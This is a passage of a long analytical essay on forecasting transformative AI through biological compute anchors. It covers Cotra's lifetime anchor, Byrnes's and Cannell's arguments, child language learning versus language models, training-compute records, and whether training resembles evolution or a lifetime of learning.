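Training a small model could take about as much computation as a brain performs in one lifetime. If the model has 10¹² parameters, runs at 10¹² FLOP/s and needs about one data point per parameter, each a second long, training takes 10²⁴ FLOP. But developers would then have matched the brain with a model that runs at a thousandth of its computing speed, and Cotra saw no reason to expect them to outdo evolution by so much. She also doubted that one-second data points would be enough, because TAI might need abilities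 that evolution selected for over years of an animal's life.

A model as large as a brain would have to learn from far less data than present networks need. For a model with 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the same calculation gives 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Reducing that to 10²⁷ FLOP would require cutting the data about 3,000-fold, and Cotra knew of no plausible way to do so quickly.

These doubts led her to the 5% weight, but it looks somewhat too low even by her own reasoning. She used the data gap to justify the factor of 1,000 and then again as a reason for the low weight, although a hypothesis with a median of 1,000 lifetimes already allows for a good deal of waste.

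### Did Cotra count the same penalty twice?

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, defends a version of the hypothesis in which developers do find a far better learner. His replies to Cotra depend on four assumptions, which he adopts for the sake of argument and does not entirely believe:

1. Human intelligence comes from a particular learning algorithm, along with a way of using what it has learned.
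2. This algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network, and not just a different architecture.
3. People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
4. Someone will work it out and use it to build TAI, and TAI will not have arrived by some unrelated route before then.

Given these assumptions, the amount of data that GPT-3 and AlphaStar needed is irrelevant. Developers who ran the brain's algorithm on similar experience should need about as much of it as a brain does to get similar results. There is also no reason to expect the scaling rules of deep networks to hold for an algorithm that isn't a deep network.

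Byrnes's objection to the manufacturing comparison is that Cotra counts human inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's estimate is already in FLOP, a unit of what human-made chips do. Byrnes illustrates the mistake with electricity. Suppose that simulating a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as the brain's 20 watts. It would be absurd to add that human artifacts are generally 1,000 times less efficient than natural ones and raise the estimate to 200 megawatts, because the 200 kilowatts already describes a human artifact. (An H100 would need only about one kilowatt, but that does not affect the logic.)

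The objection is right if Cotra's factor of 1,000 accounts for inefficient chips, because she then counted it twice. It is less convincing if the factor accounts for inefficient learning algorithms. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right program, so it leaves out the extra compute that an algorithm worse than the brain's would need. If Cotra's factor covers that extra compute, she did not count it twice, and Byrnes can remove it only by assuming that developers have the brain's algorithm.

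If they do have it, he expects the factor to be well below one, because they don't have to imitate neurons. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only send a wave of activity around a loop, and one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace such a circuit.

His answer to the efficient-market argument is that "people can't use an algorithm that doesn't yet exist." On his assumptions, this fully answers the argument, but he and Cotra were estimating different things. She asked how much training TAI would take with the algorithms of 2020. If no company had built TAI by then, that is evidence about those algorithms, but not about one that nobody has discovered.

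Byrnes does not address the point about inborn knowledge, and it still applies under his assumptions. A developer with the brain's learning algorithm would still lack whatever a newborn already knows. How much a newborn knows depends on what the genome could have contributed.

If someone does discover the algorithm, Byrnes thinks there is a more than 25% chance that developers would be less than ten years from training TAI on an industrial scale, and similar odds that a training run would cost under $10 million. He allows three to six years for turning a researcher's rough code into dependable tools. Deep learning took about seven years, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, but much of the equipment and expertise would carry over.

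Training need not take 30 years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days, so a run ten times as large on the same equipment would take 140 days, and the model would process about 80 seconds of experience every second. That speed is possible only if the algorithm can be split across many chips as easily as AlphaStar's was. The AI Impacts comparison of brains with supercomputers suggests it could not, since the machines of 2015 could not quite move data fast enough to run one brain in real time. Byrnes replies that most nerve connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, most signals would never leave their chip, and he estimates that the traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of the AI Impacts total.

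In Byrnes's version, the lifetime anchor implies a very large hardware overhang, and the date of TAI depends almost entirely on when someone makes the discovery. The 10²⁴ FLOP estimate doesn't help predict when that will happen.

### How much language does a child need?

This dispute stems from a difference in sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Researchers can measure this difference best for language, because they can count the words.

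Children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by age three, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at roughly 100 million by age 13, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts it at about 350 million by college age. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are some 230 billion words, about 660 times the college-age total. The biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*. Thirty trillion tokens would be about 66,000 times the college-age total.

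These ratios exaggerate the difference, because a large language model learns dozens of languages, programming and many facts that no student knows. Tests of grammar are a fairer comparison. *Reading Without a Reader* tested two small models from the Pythia family on BLiMP, where a model must assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. After training on about 230 billion words, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as a 13-year-old has heard, the models got 74% and 81% right, where guessing gives 50%.

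The models may have had more text than they needed. Researchers have tested this by training models on about as many words as a child hears, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) compares the results. Children handle syntax much as adults do by age five, after about 50 million words. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of constructions for which children seem to hear too few examples. Models trained on up to 100 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words helped less than one might expect.

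The models in *Baby Scale* (2026) learned from transcripts of videos recorded around children aged 6 to 36 months. They improved acceptably on grammar as the data grew, but gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. It's hard to know how much of this gap is due to the models and how much to the data. Transcripts leave out what the child could see, and *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of recordings, had only 4.67 million words from all its children combined.

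People take in far more data than GPT-3 was trained on if one counts everything that reaches the senses. Jacob Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁶ bits by the age of 30, mostly through the eyes, while GPT-3's training text came to about 5 × 10¹² bits. But people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well, so most of those bits cannot be necessary for either.

Frank also found that children become more efficient as they go along. The study treats each word as a bucket that fills up a drop at a time as the child hears the word. In the fitted model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

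(age)^κ

where κ (kappa) measures acceleration. If κ is 1, every hearing counts equally and the odds double when the child's age doubles. Parents' repeated reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese gave values of κ from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can pick up "ibex" in one trip to the zoo.

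Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about as many words as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly each word became predictable. The models' κ was close to 1.

One possible explanation is that children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature. Another is that they learn to learn, using the words they know to work out new ones. The second is more encouraging for developers, because large language models also become able to learn from a few examples, although only after far more text than any child hears. Frank's evidence does not show which explanation is right. It comes from a statistical fit rather than an experiment on children, and parents can report only the words a child says, which depend partly on the child's ability to speak.

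These findings support Byrnes's assumption that brains learn differently from current neural networks. They give weaker support to the idea that one discoverable algorithm explains the difference, because small GPT-2 models may lack abilities that larger ones have.

### From data to compute

A model that needs a hundred times as much data does not necessarily need a hundred times as much computation. GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, but its training took 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of one lifetime's worth. Processing text at human reading speed, the model uses about 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Poor sample efficiency makes the computation needed for training prohibitive only if TAI must also be as large as a brain.

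In his later essay on hardware, Byrnes also compares the computation needed to train a mind with the computation it uses in a year of work. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation that the engineer's brain performs in a year. Karnofsky's figure for this ratio in AI is several hundred million, which Byrnes takes to be an extrapolation from language models. The two ratios differ by about seven orders of magnitude, and Byrnes has no good explanation except that the algorithms differ.

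The gap is smaller for existing models. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running, and a person reads about three tokens a second, so training GPT-3 took as much arithmetic as running it at human speed for about 10,000 years. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the figure is about a million years. These ratios of training to running compute are three to five orders of magnitude larger than the brain's. The rest of Byrnes's seven orders of magnitude comes from expecting future models to need still more data.

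Carl Shulman has suggested that brains are too big for the amount of experience they get. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A network with a parameter for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which a person would take 20 million years to read. Early humans had far less time to learn, so natural selection may have produced large brains that get very little training. Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because people's skills tend to level off with practice.

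By the same rule, developers using today's methods would need about 10³⁰ FLOP, or a million lifetimes of brain computation, to train a network that size. If they could match the brain's ratio, anyone who could afford to run the AI for 20 years could afford to train it.

### Does ability depend on compute alone?

Cannell is more optimistic than Cotra and does not need Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm. In 2022 he proposed that the ability of a good learner, whether animal or machine, is roughly proportional to

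C × T

where C is the computation in each step of learning and T is the number of steps in one lifetime or training run. On this view a human outthinks a monkey because of a larger brain and a longer childhood, and the search over designs contributes little to the difference. Cannell thinks that evolution found a design that scales well long ago, and that deep learning is already competitive with it. Researchers may still need some new ideas, but he considers ideas cheap compared with the hardware for testing them.

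Cannell's evidence is a list of brains and programs ordered by C × T. A roundworm is at 10¹¹ operations, a honeybee at 10¹⁷, a cat at 2 × 10²¹, a raven at 2 × 10²² and a human at 10²⁵. Among the programs, AlexNet is at 5 × 10¹⁷, the Go program AlphaGo at 5 × 10²⁰ and GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³. The rule applies only to systems that learn efficiently. Cannell illustrates this by including the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP without learning anything. Extrapolating the growth of training runs, he gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

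The order is sensible within each group. To get a date, though, Cannell must compare brains with programs, and the result depends on how he counts operations. He counts every synapse 100 times a second, even when it is idle, as a graphics chip would. If he counted only the spikes that arrive, at 0.1 to 1 per second per synapse, a human lifetime would come to between 10²² and 10²³ operations, fewer than GPT-3's training used.

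The long-finned pilot whale is a problem for the rule even among animals. It has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a human and matures only about 50% faster, so its C × T should be at least as high as ours. Cannell replies that the open ocean offers little to learn from and little chance to use tools. This is reasonable, but it means ability also depends on what the experience contains.

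The AI models of 2025 provide another test. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* observed that it was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI scored Grok 4 at 147.4 and GPT-5 at 150 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so GPT-5's lead equaled about two months of progress. Some people suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had found.

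This is only a small violation of Cannell's rule, and xAI's public statements are so vague that Epoch AI considers its own figure for Grok 4 very uncertain. Ability has followed compute closely over factors of a thousand or more, but the methods can easily matter more when two runs differ by a factor of ten or less.

### The record since 2019

Developers have now used much more training compute than the lifetime anchor requires. The figures below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Internazionale, and the figure for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI.

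| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Lifetimes, at 10²⁴ FLOP each | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 | Beat nearly all human players at StarCraft II |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | Write fluent text that often stopped making sense |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | Hold conversations and write short programs |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | Pass many professional exams |
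| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | Solve hard mathematics and science problems |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10²⁷ | Nearly 1,000 | Do software tasks that take skilled people a day or more |

The companies publish few details, so most of these numbers are outside estimates. When Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which hardly matters over a range of four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown steadily by a factor of five per year since 2020. At that rate, going from one lifetime to a thousand takes a little over four years.

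The unadjusted hypothesis, that one lifetime's computation is enough, has failed for the algorithms developers had. Training GPT-3.5 took more than two lifetimes of compute, and GPT-4 took more than twenty. Companies had years to find uses for both, but neither had an effect comparable to the industrial revolution's. The hypothesis also fails with a higher estimate of the brain's speed. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and xAI passed that in 2025 with Grok-3.

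Cotra's adjusted version is harder to judge, because the largest known training runs have only just reached its median of 10²⁷ FLOP. That figure assumes the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have since improved, so developers probably passed the equivalent some time before 2026. This rules out much of the lower half of her distribution, unless the models of 2025 and 2026 turn out to be transformative, which would take years to show in the economy. The upper half remains possible.

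Even so, 5% now looks too low. Cotra's framework gives a median estimate of about 10³¹ FLOP for the least compute-intensive way to train an ordinary brain-sized neural network. Models trained with a ten-thousandth of that compute already do a skilled worker's job for a day at a time. They are not yet TAI, but they can do much more than one would expect if TAI really required 10,000 times as much compute.

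Byrnes's version is unaffected, since none of these developers had the algorithm he imagines. But his fourth assumption, that TAI will not arrive first by another route, has become harder to defend. Deep networks are improving quickly and may reach TAI using a thousand or a million lifetimes' worth of compute before anyone discovers how to do it with one.

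## Does building an AI resemble evolution or a lifetime of learning?

The lifetime anchor compares a training run with a childhood. Some AI researchers think this is the wrong comparison because a network starts with random parameters, so its training may have to produce some of what a child inherits through evolution as well as what a child learns.

People match the parts of AI development to biology in three different ways, and can easily slip from one to another mid-argument.

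| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime | Cost of finding a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | The training run | What the finished model does with the text in front of it | Already part of the training run |
| Tuning as evolution | The search over architectures and hyperparameters | The training run | The cost of one run times the number of runs tried |
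| Engineers as designers | None, because engineers do evolution's job | The training run | Some experiments and an unknown amount of human thought |

These mappings lead to very different values of k, the number of lifetimes of learning that the search over designs requires. In the search argument, tuning corresponds to evolution, so k could be enormous. If engineers can do evolution's job mostly by thinking, k could be ten or a hundred. If the training run itself corresponds to evolution, there is no separate k to estimate, because the run already includes the search. A forecaster who treats training as evolution and then adds an evolution-sized amount of compute for tuning has counted evolution twice.

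### Training as evolution

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman lists four ways in which training a network differs from human learning. Networks have separate phases for training and use, while people learn all the time. Networks need far more text than people do. They need large datasets to learn a skill that a person could pick up from an explanation or a few examples. And training a network on one skill can ruin its performance on another, whereas people's skills fade slowly.

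Buckman thinks the many researchers who conclude that deep learning is missing something have compared it with the wrong thing. In his view, gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and human learning corresponds to in-context learning, which happens when a finished model reads. A language model's context window is all the text it can take into account at once, including the user's request and whatever the model has written so far. If that text contains a few examples of a new task, the model can often do the next one without any change to its parameters.

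GPT-3 made this ability famous in 2020, and some researchers interpret it as meta-learning, or learning to learn. A network predicts a document better if it can pick up the document's patterns as it goes along, so gradient descent gradually builds a network that does this, using a procedure nobody wrote. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, that gradient descent produces in-context learning much as evolution produced the human capacity to learn, and that in both cases the learning itself works by a different process from the one that produced it.

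Karpathy was unsure about the last part. He recalled a study in which a network inferred a line from pairs of numbers that lay along it. The researchers found signs of something like gradient descent inside the network, and they could set a network's weights by hand so that it performed gradient descent as it read the pairs. In-context learning may therefore be a small, fast version of training.

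Buckman's comparison accounts for his four differences. Evolution and training are both slow, need a vast amount of experience and can lose old abilities. A model reading its prompt learns quickly from little data, as a person does. He adds that evolution and training are also linked mathematically, because under certain assumptions natural selection changes a trait, on average, in the direction that raises fitness fastest, just as gradient descent changes a parameter in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

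This link can't show which mapping is right, though. Daniel Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (2026) derives much the same result from mutation and selection, but it compares a training run with a lifetime and uses the result to describe a separate outer loop. The mathematics describes how a search moves, but not what the search changes or what one generation passes on to the next.

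Grimmer also gives an estimate that seems to support Buckman's view. If people have had modern language for about 100,000 years, and each person in a line of descent heard 20,000 words a day, together they heard 730 billion words. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Grimmer calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models began to succeed at about this scale.

The similarity between GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens and the 730 billion words heard by a person's ancestors is probably a coincidence. The tokens shaped GPT-3 directly, and each step of gradient descent started from the parameters that the previous step produced. A child inherits none of the words its ancestors heard, only genes that selection has slightly changed. Those words influenced the genome only through who survived and had children. Most of what a person learned disappears at death unless culture passes it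 on. Learning within a lifetime is also much faster than evolution, as Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. If a brain makes two changes a second, which Pope considers a conservative figure, it makes more than a billion in 20 years.

Evolution and training also produce results of very different sizes. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Buckman acknowledges that language models have more parameters than DNA could store, and that a model starting a new conversation knows far more than a baby. A reader of his essay replied that the useful core of a language model is probably much smaller than its parameter count suggests.

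Patel raised the same problem with Karpathy, who had called pre-training, the long first stage of training on internet text, a "crappy evolution". Patel objected that evolution mostly gives people an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pre-training both stores facts and builds the circuits that let a model reason and learn in context. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

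If Karpathy is right, only part of pre-training resembles evolution. Developers have no reliable way to train the core alone, so the size of a training run is a poor measure of how much computation it takes to find a good learner.

The other half of Buckman's mapping compares learning within a context window to a lifetime of learning, but a window of a million tokens holds only a little over two days of nonstop human reading. The model also loses whatever it worked out when the session ends, unless someone saves its notes or trains it again.

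On the other hand, a model remembers what is in its context far better than what it saw in training. Patel compared the storage available for each in a version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, that has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per training token. When the model is in use, its working record grows by about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, and much of what fills the working record may be useless. But they fit Karpathy's description of the parameters as a hazy recollection of something read long ago and the context as working memory. Adults use working memory from moment to moment, so it is an odd counterpart to a whole childhood of learning.

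For reasons like these, the heads of two AI companies have declined to compare training to just one of evolution and lifetime learning. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that pre-training lies somewhere between evolution and human learning, because a network starts as a much blanker slate than a brain does. He put in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Patel asked why, if models learn so well in context, companies build practice environments to teach them individual programs such as Slack. Amodei replied that the aim is to cover a wide range of tasks, which he expects to help models generalise, as a wide range of text did. GPT-1 trained mostly on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the web and began to generalise.

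Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, was more sceptical. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that pre-training has no human counterpart, although it is meant to fill the roles of both evolution and childhood. He said that a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

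Sutskever grants that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. He doubts it explains why they can learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. This is a good argument against the idea that children need little data because they inherit much knowledge. But it doesn't show that evolution contributed little, because the better method must have come from evolution too.

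Treating training as evolution is fairly good news for anyone hoping for TAI soon. Poor sample efficiency in training is no longer a sign that the algorithm is wrong, and developers don't need a second search on top of the training run. They also have a far better search method than evolution had. To find by trial and error how the error changes with each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, someone would have to nudge each parameter separately and run the network again every time. Backpropagation, the method used in training, finds all these slopes at once with about twice the computation of running the network once. Buckman calls this vastly more efficient than natural selection. So even if training does evolution's job, it need not take as much computation as evolution did.

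### Tuning as evolution

The search argument compares a single training run to a lifetime and developers' search over many designs to evolution. David Roodman proposed this arrangement when he reviewed a draft of Cotra's forecast in April 2020. He wanted a single model with two levels of training, an inner loop and an outer loop. One complete run of the inner loop, with its huge number of small updates, provides the information for a single step of the outer loop. In the simplest version, the total compute is S = k × L, where L is the compute for one training run and k is the number of designs that developers try.

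Roodman made his proposal because he objected to how Cotra combined her hypotheses. She gave each one a probability and averaged their distributions. He thought this threw away information, because all the hypotheses were estimates of the same quantity. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result.

Averaging the distributions from two hypotheses can give a very different answer from multiplying them. Suppose one hypothesis puts the training compute for TAI around 10²⁷ FLOP and another around 10³⁹, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The average has two peaks with little probability between them, while the product has a single peak around 10³³, which is unlikely under either hypothesis.

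Defenders of Cotra's method reply that each of her hypotheses describes a different way developers might build the first TAI, rather than a measurement of the same thing, and that at most one will turn out to be true. On this view, averaging the hypotheses would be like going to the station at five to meet a friend whose train arrives at either two or eight.

The reply is right about multiplication, but Roodman did not insist on multiplying mechanically. He mainly argued that forecasters should look for the least implausible way to reconcile the different frameworks. The two-level model does this without combining any distributions, because lifetime learning and evolution become factors in one calculation instead of rival estimates. Cotra's lifetime anchor gives a figure for L, but the model still lacks an estimate of k, which may be ten or ten billion.

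Grimmer gives a more exact account of what the upper level is searching for. Suppose that a child faces a series of tasks and that failing any one of them may be fatal. The chance of surviving childhood is then the product of the chances of surviving each task. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(chance of surviving childhood) = Σ log(chance of surviving task *n*).

Natural selection pushes this sum up. A child who learns slowly does badly, even if they eventually become very skilled, because the early terms are so low. Evolution therefore favours genes that make the whole course of learning quick and safe, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. Machine-learning researchers had already used the same kind of sum, adding up a network's performance at every stage of training, to find good starting weights and learning rules.

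Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, built a small working example of the two loops. They evolved the starting weights of neural networks over thousands of generations. In each generation, every network trained briefly on a task, and the program picked the ones that then performed best. It bred the next generation from those networks' starting weights, with random noise added, so nothing a network had learned passed directly to its offspring.

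On a task of matching plants and animals with their attributes, unevolved networks needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target. After 4,000 generations of evolution, 148 passes were enough. Before this training, the evolved networks' error was no lower than at the start of evolution, so they had not inherited the answers. In a separate test, networks had to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps. Without training, evolved networks dropped it after about five steps, slightly sooner than unevolved ones.

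This fairly directly supports the idea that an outer loop can produce a better learner without producing a more knowledgeable one. However, the networks and tasks were tiny, and the editors of the journal *eLife* described the evidence as incomplete. The search also required training a whole population 4,000 times, so finding a single fast learner probably took more computation than the 1,449 passes it saved. Such a search saves computation overall only if many later learners can use the result.

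AI developers are well placed here because they can copy a successful design for free. Hyperparameter tuning is the part of their work that most resembles evolution, because a better learning rate helps a network learn without teaching it anything about the world.

The comparison with evolution fits the learning method less well. As Grimmer notes, developers usually train networks with one of a few standard methods that people wrote by hand. Evolution had to find the brain's learning method as well as its settings, so the number of designs it tried is a poor guide to how many values of the learning rate a company will have to test. Byrnes once guessed that developers of a brain-like learner would need 10 to 100 full runs to get the settings right, though he said he had no particular basis for the number. At 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime, those runs would take between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, less than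 xAI used for Grok 4.

### Engineers in evolution's place

Byrnes's guess is low because he expects people to do most of the design. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he says that a project would resemble evolution only if it met three criteria:

1. People write an outer program that searches automatically for an inner program.
2. The outer program does most of the real design work, and its authors don't understand how the inner program operates.
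3. The inner program is the AGI, and can answer a question without any help from the outer one.

Evolution meets all three criteria. It designed the brain from scratch, and people can solve hard problems without further evolution. Byrnes expects AGI projects to meet at most two. Hyperparameter search fails the second criterion because it adjusts the settings of a program that people wrote. A system that keeps training itself while it works would fail the third, and Byrnes considers such a system a likely route to AGI.

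He prefers to compare the genome with source code, using a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man as his example:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code for training and running the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained player |

Evolution has no row in this table, because the engineers who wrote the code have taken over its role.

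Byrnes bases this picture partly on the record of engineers who copied nature. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, the first builders of walking robots studied how animals move, and people who want to turn sunlight into fuel study photosynthesis. They all tried to understand how the natural version worked, applied what physics they knew, and tested and revised their designs, rather than breeding thousands of random machines and keeping the best. He adds that people also devised every well-known learning algorithm.

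A commenter on the essay replied that machine learning differs from these other fields because it already relies on training, which is an enormous automated search. Networks have become much more capable with fairly little change in the programs that train them, so later successes may come the same way. Byrnes agreed that the historical record could give the argument only limited support. But he pointed out that people had made important changes to the training programs, such as introducing the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

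His better argument explains why people should write some programs and leave others to automatic search. Search is most useful when a program takes little compute to run but is too complicated to write by hand. For example, nobody could write down every shape and colour of truck that a truck-recognition program must handle, but the program can label thousands of pictures a second, so a search can run millions of tests. By contrast, a learning algorithm may take weeks on a supercomputer to test, but it works by simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again and that large things consist of smaller ones.

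The difference in running time limits how much information a search can produce. If one trial takes a month and reveals which of two designs is better, ten years of trials would provide 120 bits. A company that tested a thousand designs at a time and kept the best would get about ten bits a month, or 1,200 in ten years, about as much as 150 characters of plain text. That is enough to choose the values of many settings but far too little to invent a complicated learning algorithm from nothing. AlphaStar's training, by comparison, drew on many gigabytes of information from its games.

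This calculation depends on trials being slow. Byrnes expects a full run of an early AGI program to take weeks or months at least, since a human brain takes years to build up common sense and the first such programs would barely work. But developers can often learn something from a small model that trains in minutes, and Byrnes expects them to run small tests too. An automatic search could also use small models, and so try a great many designs. If results from small models predict which designs will succeed at full size, his limit mostly disappears.

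Byrnes also thinks that an algorithm found by search will run slowly. A large network can in principle imitate any program, but only by multiplying grids of numbers. If the algorithm has to sort a list or store a record, the search may produce a clumsy imitation of what ordinary code does in a few steps. He expects this to make the algorithm several orders of magnitude slower. A commenter thought the slowdown would be much less than tenfold for nearly any algorithm people care about, because developers can choose an architecture that suits their chips. Neither of them had measured the slowdown, which would affect a forecast far more if Byrnes is right.

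### The bitter lesson and learned learning algorithms

The sharpest criticism in the comments was that Byrnes had ignored the bitter lesson, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that, in the history of AI, general methods that improve with more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. By this reasoning, researchers who design learning algorithms by hand should lose to researchers who let a computer search for them. Grimmer makes the same point and compares a hand-written training method to the grammar rules that earlier AI researchers wrote by hand.

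The critic also cited Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms. Clune wants computers to search for architectures, learning algorithms and training environments, until people have little left to design. If this worked, it would resemble evolution more than anything AI companies usually do.

Byrnes replied that Sutton's successful examples are all learning algorithms that people wrote. He takes the lesson to be that people should stop writing facts about the world, such as the value of a queen in chess, into programs and let the programs learn them. Sutton's own work supports this reading. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. They draw on the ideas behind continual backprop, a training method Sutton and other researchers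 devised.

The critic's more specific counterexample was a 2021 study by John Co-Reyes and colleagues, whose automated search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a well-known method for learning from rewards. Byrnes was not persuaded, because the researchers already knew the method was good and had made sure their search could express it. The search supplied one formula, and he estimated that the program around it would take thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers could also explain why the formula made sense, which would hardly be possible for a brain-like algorithm that evolved from scratch.

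Byrnes conceded, however, that automated searches over designs are valuable and that, for all he knew, AGI might be only a few such searches away, although he doubted it. He claimed only that they would not do most of the design work. This weakens the essay as a reply to the search argument, because a search can take a lot of compute even if it supplies only the last few details, so someone can accept everything he says about who designs AI and still think that k is large.

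In-context learning is a harder case for Byrnes. He wrote that an AGI should be able to read a book and understand the subject better afterwards. A commenter observed that GPT-3 could already do this with a 1,000-word article, using a method that gradient descent had found and nobody understood. By Byrnes's own criteria, this looks like a small success for the evolution analogy. He answered that it was the wrong kind of learning, because GPT-3 could combine ideas it already had but could not develop many layers of new ideas, each building on the last. He thought a model could not learn linear algebra without changing its parameters, just as a person could not learn it without changing their synapses.

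The commenters disagreed about whether this was a real limit. One suggested that a model could record what it learned in an external memory and consult it later. Another found it strange that a model might store its knowledge of English in its parameters and its knowledge of French in external memory, and thought it would have to update its parameters somehow. But the update rule might also come from training, and then people would still not have designed it.

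Evidence since then counts against Byrnes on this point. Models now do software tasks that take skilled people a day or more, without developers having to retrain them partway through. That goes well beyond recombining a few familiar ideas. It is still far short of what a person learns over years on a job, and the work by Sutton and others on continual learning suggests that current methods have shortcomings.

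Byrnes had argued against a fully automatic approach. One commenter thought that slow progress in meta-learning was a reason to expect this approach to need about 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, but not a reason to rule it out. At 10²⁴ FLOP per lifetime, that is a billion lifetimes instead of 10,000. The estimate was a rough guess from 2021, but it shows how much the forecast depends on whether training can find a good learner by itself.

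Engineers also have to supply more than a learning algorithm. Byrnes thinks the brain has a separate system that decides which experiences count as rewards, and he expects developers to write their own version, starting with something simple and improving it by trial and error. A case Sutskever described to Patel suggests this could be hard. A man who lost his emotions after a brain injury could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions tell people how well they are doing long before the final result is known, and that evolution built this in. He also thinks emotions are fairly simple, so engineers might be able to write something equivalent, but if they can't, they will have to search for it.

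Another commenter proposed adding a row for evolution to Byrnes's table. The row would match evolution with the whole field of AI research, where pieces of code compete for users and for researchers' attention over thousands of days. Byrnes's engineers would still design the code, but many would fail, and everyone else would copy the ones who succeeded. Unlike mutations, the engineers' changes would be deliberate.

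Such a search could need quite little computation. Sutskever points out that AlexNet's creators used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he thinks would equal about two modern chips. These are the experiments that worked, though, and a fair estimate of the computation used in the search would include the failures. Patel adds that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it with more and more computation.

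## What did evolution contribute, and what would it cost to repeat?

Anyone who builds an artificial learner has to supply what a child gets from evolution. Nearly all of that comes as DNA. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

### How much fits in a genome?

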